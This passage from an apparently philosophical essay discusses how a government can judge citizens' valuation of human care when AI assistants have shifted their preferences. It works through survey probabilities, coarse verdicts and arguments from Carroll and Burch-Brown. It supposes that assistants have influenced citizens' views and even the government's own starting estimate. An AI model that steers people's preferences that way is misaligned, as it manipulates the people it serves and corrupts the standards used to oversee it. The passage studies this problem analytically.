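| The survey, with s = 5 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 46% |
| The survey, with s = 20 | 99.9% | 71% | 39% |
| The survey, with s = 60 | 99% | 64% | 37% |
| No survey | 99% | 63% | 37% |

A government that has almost no idea how much the assistants have shifted people can still be confident that V is above 20, so it shouldn't abolish human care. That government also has a weak reason to think V is above 50. Even a government that knows the size of the shift quite well can't say whether V is above 60.

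The critic will object that the 99% in the last row comes entirely from the government's starting guess, which the assistants may have influenced too. If they had lowered that guess from 55 to 45, the probability that V is above 50 would fall from 63% to 37%, and the government would no longer think V is probably above 50. The probability that V is above 20 would fall only from 99% to 95%, so changing that answer would take a far larger influence.

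Coarse verdicts are also easier to defend when people disagree about whose version of the citizens should count. Carroll and colleagues call a case unambiguous if some policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could come about. Sending inspectors to make sure that carers change dirty sheets might qualify, since citizens before and after the assistants would all want it. They would not all agree on an exact number of nurses. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a changing person to serve.

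Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, answers Lenman in a similar way. For statistical reasons, people can have good grounds to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if they don't know most of what will follow from a particular act. A government could likewise have good reason to keep carers' skills alive and let old people choose between a nurse and a machine where it can, without knowing what is best for any one of them.

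But the baseline is meant for judging the assistants, and a coarse one is less useful for that. With no usable survey, the government can only estimate that V is between about 25 and 85. If the assistants had talked the citizens down to 5, this range would be enough to show that something had gone wrong, but the government can't use it to determine whether 40 is too low.
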